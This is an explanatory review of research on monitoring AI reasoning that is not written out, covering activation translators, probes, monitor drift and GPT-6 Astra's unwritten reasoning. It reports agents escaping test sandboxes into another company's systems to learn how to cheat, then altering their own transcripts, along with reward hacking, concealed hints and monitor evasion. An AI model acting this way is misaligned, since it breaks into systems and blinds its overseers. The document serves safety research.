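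Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions give very noisy tables that spoil the average, so they sort the hidden states into groups, calculate a table for each group and mostly discard the groups that translate badly. In their tests, the new lens was better at showing the intermediate values that models use in reasoning. They present this work as preliminary.

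According to a summary in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the original Jacobian lens revealed a small set of concepts that a model can put into words and uses to reason from one step to the next, while more automatic processing happens outside this set. If this is right, reasoning over several steps should be easier to translate into words than the quick associations that can bias an answer.

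Any lens of this kind produces a list of words, and the same list can fit very different thoughts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, an overseer still has to know whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The overseer also has to know whether the model has this as a goal, believes it to be true or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim, a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar states.

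### Translators that answer questions

Sentences can express these distinctions, so researchers have trained language models to describe hidden states in sentences. In LatentQA, a method developed by Pan and colleagues, one language model, the translator, receives a hidden state from another model and a question about it. The researchers choose hidden states for which they know the answer, and train the translator to produce it. In one example, a user has asked for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the hidden state comes from later in the conversation. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

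Karvonen and colleagues call these translators activation oracles ("activations" is another name for hidden states). They found that the oracles answer questions better after training on a more general task, reconstructing text from a hidden state. In one version, the oracle has to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came just before the hidden state.

Researchers check an oracle by asking it questions whose answers they know. Its main weakness is that they can train it only where they have an independent way to find out what a hidden state contains. The most important questions for an overseer, such as why a model acted as it did, have no known answers, so the oracle has to generalise from easier cases.

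Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained several oracles and were cautious about the results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by 10 percent. The oracles also gave confident but made-up explanations. When asked about a model's reply on bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable. A question makes this kind of invention easier because its wording hints at what sort of answer would sound right. The researchers used a simple training recipe with a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

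### Translators trained to be reversible

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly describe a different approach, which doesn't require anyone to know what a hidden state contains. If a description captures the contents of a hidden state, it should be possible to rebuild the hidden state from the description. They train two networks together, both copies of the model they want to read:

1. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
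2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the hidden state.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reproduction is close to the original.
4. The reconstructor learns from the same examples to make closer reproductions.

The pair is called a natural language autoencoder. If h is the hidden state, z the description and R(z) the reproduction, training minimises the average of

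‖h − R(z)‖²

and the researchers report the result as

score = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A score of 1 means the hidden state was reproduced perfectly, and 0 means the reproduction was no better than always guessing the average hidden state. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. To avoid this, the researchers give both networks initial training before reinforcement learning begins. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads passages of text and describes what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to continue them. The verbalizer first learns to write in this style, and a penalty during reinforcement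 learning discourages it from drifting too far. The researchers acknowledge that the initial training introduces unknown biases, since the first descriptions are one model's guesses about another.

### Checking the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the descriptions by rewording them, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reproductions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

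The researchers edited the descriptions to test whether they bear on what a model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description of the model's hidden state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reproductions to the model's hidden state. When they made this change large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended with "mouse" or "house".

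A second experiment is more convincing, because pushing a model towards the word "mouse" might produce mice even if the description was inaccurate. A user asked for an odd number, but a line in the model's instructions offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference to the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit hadn't introduced the idea of odd numbers, so it must have affected something that the choice of number depended on. The setup was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

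The researchers also compared the descriptions with independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples. In another case, they asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this.

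### What the translators make up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, which more training didn't reduce. Most errors are close to the text's actual content. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. A description's broad theme is more often right than its details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring positions. Deleting true statements also harms the reproduction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single statement is true.

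These checks all concern statements about the text the model was reading, which anyone can compare with the text itself. The researchers have no such record of what the model was thinking. They assume the same rules of thumb apply to statements about its thinking, which is plausible, but errors could be more common where nobody can catch them. Kunz and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they decoded free thought in people.

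The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may draw inferences from a hidden state that the original model never made. A probe is too simple to do much of this, but it finds only what someone trained it to look for. The verbalizer can report things nobody thought to ask about, such as the model's belief that its user was Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that their method describes what a hidden state contains at one point and can't show which procedure a model is carrying out. A description might include the number 66 in the middle of a long multiplication without revealing that the model was adding up a column. Restructured reasoning would therefore still be hard to follow even with an accurate translator. Some information may also be impossible to put into words.

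The method is also impractical for translating every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state it reads. The researchers therefore have to choose which positions to translate.

### Translators in Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how models work. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that the team's priorities had changed. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going well. The team now favours research that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because more of the models' reasoning takes place without appearing in what they write.

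Anthropic now runs monitors based on translation tools on models in use. Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the limits that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported in May suggest why. A monitor that acted on every alarming sentence would often act on something the tool had made up, and one that read only a sample of hidden states could miss an important one. The tools seem better suited to raising suspicions that people then check in some other way, as the researchers did in the Russian case.

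### Asking the model afterwards

The easiest way to recover unwritten steps is to ask the model for them after it answers. OpenAI found that follow-up questions generally help a monitor. But the model can use both the question and its answer when it writes the explanation, so the explanation may be new reasoning that connects the two rather than a record of the original steps.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give reasons to use their verbalizer, rather than a follow-up question, to find out whether a model suspected that it was being tested. When asked afterwards, the model can go back over the whole conversation and connect clues that it hadn't connected at the time. The verbalizer receives a single hidden state, so they speculate that it has less opportunity to do this. They also point out that a follow-up question relies on the model's honesty, which an overseer may be unsure of. The verbalizer's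 reward depends on describing the hidden state fully, so it may report something that the model would conceal.

An honest model can still give a false account of its reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers misreported why they chose a pair of stockings, though they had no reason to lie. If a language model had internalized the column-by-column method of long multiplication that Bai and colleagues found in their small network, it would probably still describe multiplying row by row, with correct arithmetic in every line, because people usually explain it that way in the many explanations the model has read.

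Such an explanation still helps in checking the answer, but it is much harder to check as an account of what the model did. Someone would have to look inside the model for a value that only one of the two methods uses and test whether the answer depends on it. Changing the numbers in the question and asking again wouldn't help, because both methods give the same product for any pair of numbers.

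## Detecting misconduct when there is no written trace

An overseer who can't tell how a model multiplied two numbers may still be able to tell whether it cheated. This takes much less than a full account of the reasoning, because the monitor only has to detect one property. Probes suit this job. Researchers train one on hidden states from runs in which a model misbehaved and from runs in which it didn't. The simplest kind computes

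score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The monitor flags any run that scores above a chosen threshold. Nobody has to translate the hidden state into words, and the calculation is tiny compared with running a second language model. Taylor and colleagues report that developers are starting to use simple probes in some products.

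### A hint that changes the answer

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether probes can make up for the loss of written steps. They gave the same questions to models that write their steps and models that don't. Some questions included an added sentence in which the user suggests an answer and asks what the model thinks. The researchers tried to detect when a model relied on this hint, as a stand-in for behaviour such as using a leaked answer key or giving in to a user's opinion.

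One question is about Janet, who sells her spare duck eggs and makes $18 a day. If the user suggests 18 and the model answers 18, the model may have copied the hint or worked out the answer. So the researchers ran every question twice, with and without the hint. They counted a run as relying on the hint only if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint, so it had to judge what the model would have answered without the hint.

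The hints in these tests were always correct. Wrong hints would have made the monitor's job too easy, because it could have detected nearly all the reliance by comparing the answer with the hint. A model working alone rarely arrives at a particular wrong answer. The silent models did so less than 1 percent of the time in maths and less than 10 percent on common-sense questions.

All the models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One answered immediately, one wrote its steps, and two reasoned in six silent thoughts. One silent model used CODI, which ties the reasoning to written steps at a single point, and the other used SIM-CoT, which ties each thought to a written step.

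At first the silent models didn't use the hints. CODI's accuracy in maths even fell from 55.5 to 30.7 percent when the prompt contained the correct answer. The researchers trained all the models further until they followed hints, which raised CODI's accuracy with a hint to 94.5 percent and hardly changed its accuracy without one. They also saved versions during this training so that they could compare models that relied on hints to different degrees.

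### Readers, translations and probes

The researchers tried several monitors. The simplest flagged every answer that matched the hint. Another was a larger language model that read the written response, with instructions on what to look for but no training examples. The researchers also trained text-based monitors on labelled runs. These received the question and the model's visible output. For the silent models, some also received the thoughts translated into words by the logit lens or by SIM-CoT's own decoder. The last monitor was a probe that read the hidden states at the answer.

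The researchers scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run that relied on the hint than to a randomly chosen run that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The table shows the average AUROC for the trained monitors. The researchers trained each monitor on one set of maths problems or common-sense questions and also tested it on a different set.

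| Model | Monitor | Maths | New maths | Questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | Text reader | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No steps | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | Text reader | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Reader with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
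| SIM-CoT | Reader with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The probe did best in most settings. On familiar maths problems it scored about the same for all four models, so a monitor with access to hidden states could detect misconduct almost as well without written steps.

Reading the written steps worked as well as the probe in maths but much less well on common-sense questions. The difference seems to come from how often the steps and the answer disagree. In one maths problem, the model's last step gave 80, but it answered 60, as the user had suggested. In maths, the answer contradicted the last step in 79 percent of the runs that relied on the hint and 4 percent of the others. On common-sense questions, the steps did not mention the chosen option in 26 percent of the runs that relied on the hint and 7 percent of the others. It is easy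 to write a plausible sentence in favour of almost any common-sense answer, so the steps often support the hinted one.

To check this explanation, the researchers forced a mismatch in the common-sense runs that relied on a hint by replacing their reasoning with reasoning from unrelated questions. The text reader's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Translating the silent thoughts helped in maths. A reader that saw only the question and the answer scored about 0.81 for either silent model, and the logit lens raised this to 0.89, close to the probe. The translations added nothing on the common-sense questions. SIM-CoT's decoder was disappointing in both subjects. For a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve, its output included "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" several times. The stronger link between thoughts and written steps in SIM-CoT therefore didn't make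 the model easier to monitor than CODI.

### How far the result goes

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task, and on how much of the model's internals the monitor can see, than on whether the reasoning is written. Their results on familiar data support this much more than their results on new common-sense questions do. On the new questions, the probe's score fell by 0.05 for the model that wrote its steps and 0.06 for the model that took none, but by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT. The probe for SIM-CoT scored 0.53, which is close to guessing and below the 0.63 that the crudest monitor got by flagging every match with the hint. These results are more worrying than those on familiar data because an overseer usually has to monitor a model on inputs that differ from the training examples.

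It also isn't certain that the probes detected the use of a hint. Because the hints were correct, a model that nearly always follows them counts as relying on one whenever it would have got the question wrong without the hint. A monitor could therefore score well by recognising questions too hard for the model. This may be why a text reader reached 0.87 in maths for the model without steps, even though it was given only a question and a number.

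The experiment is also limited because following a hint takes no reasoning. The model with no steps learned to do it almost perfectly, and on the common-sense questions it was also the easiest model to probe. Written steps are most valuable for catching misconduct that a model can't carry out without them, such as a long plan, and this experiment didn't test any such misconduct. The common-sense questions are a particularly weak test because other studies found that removing the silent thoughts doesn't lower accuracy on such questions.

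The study covers one small model and one kind of misconduct, which the researchers had to train into it. Each trained monitor also needed more than a thousand labelled examples. The larger language model that read the written steps had no labelled examples and still scored 0.87 on the new maths problems, the same as CODI's probe, though it had the hint and instructions describing the kinds of mismatch to look for. Even where a probe can replace the written steps, the overseer may have to collect examples of the misconduct in advance.

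### Arguing for an answer chosen in advance

Probes can also help when a model writes out its reasoning but leaves out what influenced its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts a hinted answer and argues for it as though it had reached that answer independently. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a label hidden in the formatting of the prompt.

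As in the other experiment, the monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. The written reasoning may look equally convincing in either case.

The researchers compared their probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the question, the hint and all the written reasoning. A probe that read the hidden state before the model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano. A probe that read the hidden state at the end of the reasoning did better, though only slightly for Llama. In a harder test, the early probe also had to recognise cases in which the model would go on to resist the hint, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. A developer could use the early probe to stop a suspect run before the model generates the reasoning.

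The comparison favours the probes in two ways. For two of the three kinds of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin first removed every run whose reasoning mentioned the hint, which are the runs a text reader would catch most easily. They also trained a separate probe for each combination of model, question set and kind of hint, whereas GPT-5-nano had only its instructions. Ferreira and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training their text readers on the same labels as their probes. For the model that wrote its steps, the probe was no better than the text readers in maths but clearly better on common-sense questions.

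*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* reports a similar result for a more serious property, whether a reasoning model's final response will be unsafe. A simple probe on the model's hidden states during its written reasoning predicted this significantly better than people, capable language models or trained classifiers did from reading the text.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which part of the reasoning it reads. Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had pointed to. In one layer of Qwen, on questions with an expert's hint, the probes were right 99 percent of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95 percent near the end, but in the middle their accuracy was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A monitor that sampled only the middle would have found almost no sign of the hint.

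### Harmful reasoning behind an acceptable answer

When a hint changes a model's answer, the answer contains some evidence of it. An overseer of a model that reasons without written steps might worry more about harmful reasoning that doesn't show in the answer. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) deliberately creates such a case in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, using Coconut's method of reasoning without written steps.

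The experiment used 12,000 stories about everyday moral choices, 10,000 of them for training. Each came with two five-step lines of reasoning, one that respects a moral norm and one that considers deception and harmful options. Ramjee trained the model to follow the harmful line when the prompt contained a certain cue, but still give an acceptable answer. The answer could be harmful only when the prompt contained both this cue and a second one.

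This set-up avoids having to interpret the thoughts, because a model counts as reasoning harmfully if adding the second cue makes its answer harmful. The answers were acceptable 94.2 percent of the time with neither cue and 91.7 percent of the time with the first cue alone, so someone reading them would have noticed almost nothing. With both cues, 87.6 percent of the answers were harmful.

Ramjee trained a separate probe for each silent thought on runs in which the harm showed in the answer, then tested the probes on runs in which it didn't. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

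| Silent thought | Accuracy when the answers look alike (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 71.2 |
| 5 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 58.3 |

Ramjee interprets the decline as planning followed by suppression, in which the model considers the harmful option early and then steers back to an acceptable answer. Alternatively, the later thoughts may become more alike because they lead to the same answer. In either case, a monitor applied only at the end would miss most of what the first probe caught. But Ferreira's group got its best results at the answer, so an overseer can't choose one place to look without knowing what kind of misconduct to expect.

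A probe could also have produced these results by learning to recognise the first cue, which was present in every run that Ramjee labelled harmful and absent from every run labelled harmless, in both training and testing. The cue's effect would presumably be strongest in the first thought and fade afterwards. Ramjee's design rules out this problem for the second cue but not for the first. A better test would use several cues and check whether a probe trained on one works on the others.

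Ramjee acknowledges that deliberately trained behaviour may differ from misconduct that arises on its own, and that larger models may not separate the two kinds of reasoning so neatly. The experiment still shows that acceptable answers are poor evidence about silent reasoning. The model had learned to give a harmful answer as soon as a second cue appeared, and its ordinary answers gave almost no sign of this.

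### Keeping a probe accurate

Ferreira's scores fell on new questions, which is a common problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations that differ from the training data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an ordinary probe trained on one set of maths problems scored an AUROC of only 0.63 on another set for the same model. Describing each hidden state by how it relates to a fixed set of reference examples raised the score to 0.75.

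Developers also update their models, which changes the hidden states. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines what happens when a developer leaves an old probe in place after an update. The probe can get worse without its AUROC changing, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raised every score by 0.2, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but many harmless runs would cross the threshold.

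*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares ways to detect model updates that damage a probe. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of the damaging updates, while checking the order of the scores missed most of them. A general check for changes in the hidden states also caught most, but it flagged about half of the harmless updates too. The paper also describes an earlier test in which researchers used unlabelled text to realign the new hidden states with the old ones, and recovered much of the lost accuracy in all 111 cases that needed it.

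Training pressure can also weaken monitors of internal states, as it can weaken monitors that read text.

### Known faults and unforeseen plans

Even a probe that stays accurate detects only what its training examples had in common. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews detectors for several kinds of misconduct and finds that their users must already know which behaviour to look for and, in most cases, supply labelled examples of it. These requirements can be met for familiar misconduct such as cheating on coding tasks, which is now common enough to provide plenty of examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this cheating in AI agents as it happens. Goodfire sells monitoring tools, so it has an interest in the result, but *Breaking Bad* (2026) also cites the work as evidence that probes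 can catch cheating that readers of the chain of thought miss.

Written reasoning can reveal a plan that nobody thought to look for. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire, they were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on the test. Probably nobody had collected labelled examples of agents breaking into another company for that reason to train a probe on. A probe for ordinary cheating might have given some of these runs a high score, but that wouldn't have shown where the agents were going or why.

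In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post on the official reports, Henry (2026) notes that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from a message board the agents used. OpenAI says its system for monitoring chains of thought wasn't running at the time, but would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been. This is the company's own judgement after the fact, but it is plausible, because a reader can look for something as general as what Korbak and colleagues call "the intent to misbehave" and recognise it in a plan it has never seen before.

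The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. The agents believed a scorer would read them and researched ways to edit or delete them. Investigators from METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated and couldn't rule out that they had missed better-hidden ones. Hidden states might have provided an independent check on the parts the agents altered.

Several groups are trying to build monitors of hidden states that rely less on knowing the misconduct in advance. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misconduct down into 18 component signs and trains a probe for each. A new kind of misconduct might still set off some of the probes if it involves some of the same signs. *Breaking Bad* instead looks for a state in which things are going badly for the model, on the grounds that people tend to cheat when they are missing their goals.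 This requires no examples of cheating, but a model may also misbehave when things are going well.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* presents a method that uses no labels. It compares a suspect model with a clean reference model on ordinary text and looks for computation that the reference can't account for. This can expose an unexpected behaviour, but it requires a reference known to be clean, and it audits a finished model instead of monitoring it in use.

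Translators are the closest substitute for a written trace because they can reveal something nobody asked about. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translator to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody knows whether any of these tools would have given a warning in July. Henry found no mention in the reports of anyone reading the hidden states of the main model involved, and METR's investigators could no longer run it by the time they arrived.

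## Frontier models that do more of their reasoning unwritten

Investigators could reconstruct the July break-in mainly because the agents had written so much down. Newer models can solve harder problems before they write anything. Much of this ability seems to come from general training and larger scale, without any method designed to remove written steps. The sharpest jump so far came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

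### Harder problems with no written steps

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on competition maths problems that they must answer without writing out any working. It measures each problem's difficulty by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. A model's time horizon is the student time for problems that the model gets right half the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had little time for testing and warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

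The institute returned to the subject in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Phoenix (凤凰网), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the institute's newer estimates of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for any model the institute had tested earlier.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a broader test with 37 sets of tasks, from science questions to sudoku. Its researchers fitted a curve that can be written as

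success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. On the short-answer tasks, this gave Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, but with k at only 0.28. On so flat a curve, success is already down to 80 percent for problems that take a person one minute, and it takes until 150 minutes to reach 50 percent. The horizon is therefore poorly defined. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the sets, and there were too few long problems to show where it fails.

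The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The horizon dropped to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. One commenter objected that Astra might solve some two-hour problems, in which case the imaginary failures make the estimate too low. The imaginary sets had less effect on the length of problem that Astra gets right 80 percent of the time, which was 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with them. Answers without written steps are therefore still unreliable on all but short problems.

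Results on individual tasks don't depend on the curve. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written steps.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Harder abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
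| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

The lookups are the most relevant to the argument from necessity because each one needs the result of the one before. Astra followed chains of up to ten without an error. It improved much less on sudoku, which often requires trying a number and backtracking, so a single horizon doesn't show the large differences between kinds of reasoning.

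From data up to April 2026, the team behind these tasks had made a median forecast that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached that level in September 2026.

### The link with pretraining

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Researchers often measure its success by perplexity:

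perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next token))

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how each stage of development affects two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written steps and controlling what the chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity after pretraining correlated with better reasoning without written steps, and some architectural changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their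 chains of thought.

A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that a model's perplexity after pretraining strongly predicts what it can later do without written steps. A plausible reason is that people often write down a result without showing the working. A model that predicts such text well has to do some of the working in a single forward pass, so ordinary pretraining incidentally rewards unwritten computation.

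OpenAI and Anthropic have both released perplexity scores for their pretrained models. OpenAI has also published how these scores relate to its models' time horizons without written steps, and draganover wants all leading developers to do the same.

Even with those figures, a correlation couldn't show how much of the change comes from better prediction itself. Developers often lower perplexity by making models larger, and larger models usually have more layers. Astra also reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, as looped transformers do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded publicly to that report that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, which dates from 2023. If he is right, extra depth can hardly be the main reason Astra's horizon is more than eight times as long as Sol's, and Astra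 must be using its depth much better. Some outside observers think the jump is too big for a general gain in ability to explain, but OpenAI hasn't published the details of Astra's design and training that they would need to settle the question.

### Filler text that carries no information

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) provides more evidence that general training is enough. In its experiment, 13 models answered problems immediately, and then again after meaningless filler text, usually the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every problem, so it held no information about any of them. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems had four-digit numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

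| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

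The gain reached 13 points with the best filler. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert filler into its replies as they did for most other models. They also warn that selection effects may have distorted the result.

Filler tokens let a model compute at more positions in parallel. They add almost nothing to the number of steps it can take in sequence, because every position passes through the same layers. Filler should help with long multiplication, since the products of the digit pairs don't depend on one another.

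Extra room for computation doesn't fully explain why filler helps. Different models did best with different kinds of filler. When Qwen counted the variables in a piece of code, a list of animal names helped it much more than Fibonacci numbers did. In one multiplication test, filler helped Qwen even though the researchers had blocked the filler positions from accessing the question, so some of the benefit must come from something other than work on the problem.

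Baherwani and colleagues note that models in earlier studies could use filler only after special training. Ryan Greenblatt found in 2025 that recent models could use it without such training, and that repeating the question also helped. The ability seems to have come with better models. When Baherwani's team tried to strengthen it in Qwen, neither reinforcement learning nor training on examples produced a lasting benefit.

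Astra can also use filler tokens. On competition maths, its baseline score of 77 percent rose by 9.5 points with 100 filler tokens and by 12.4 points with 500, then levelled off. But on a numerical test of strategic reasoning, ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

In another experiment, Baherwani's team told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" to a multiplication problem whenever the answer was odd, so the model had to check a property of an answer it never wrote down. Filler raised its success rate on odd answers from 33.5 to 44.5 percent and didn't make it worse on even ones. Filler made no significant difference with two more complicated rules. The researchers don't claim that filler would help a model evade a monitor in a realistic case, and the gains are small compared with what models gain by writing out their steps.

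### How well monitors can read Astra

OpenAI tested Astra with the evaluations that Guan and colleagues developed. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor and saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or all of these. It still did much better when it could read the chain than when it saw only the actions and output. Compared with Sol, Astra was harder to monitor from its chain alone at most chain lengths, and also harder when the monitor saw everything. Astra was easier to monitor from its actions and output alone, so access to the chain improved monitoring less for Astra than for Sol.

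OpenAI traces most of the decline to shorter chains. Astra often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and it wrote empty or nearly empty chains more often than Sol. At medium reasoning effort, it scored lower than Sol on almost every test. When both models wrote longer chains of similar length, the difference largely disappeared on three tests, including one in which the model could complete a coding task only by cheating.

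Chain length didn't explain everything. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion, and longer chains didn't fix this. Although Astra's reasoning had become less open about the influence, its final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. On the impossible coding tasks, some of Astra's shorter chains described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, where Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. A monitor can easily read such a chain, but has to recognise that the harmless description refers to a workaround.

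The better results from actions alone are only partly reassuring. In one test, Astra scored higher because it hid its misconduct less skillfully than Sol did. In two others, OpenAI attributed the difference to monitor errors.

All these tests measured Astra's normal behavior. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it succeeded more often than Sol, though the company thinks this risk is largely limited to tasks Astra can do without written reasoning.

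### Control over the chain of thought

OpenAI's March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could shape their written reasoning when told to. Its more than 13,000 tasks combined ordinary problems with instructions about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain keyword. The models followed these instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing, but still didn't correct it. The result is reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its chain of thought when asked probably can't keep a plan out of it either.

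The result didn't hold for long. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. In its own test, the UK institute measured 48 percent for Sol and 93 percent for Astra.

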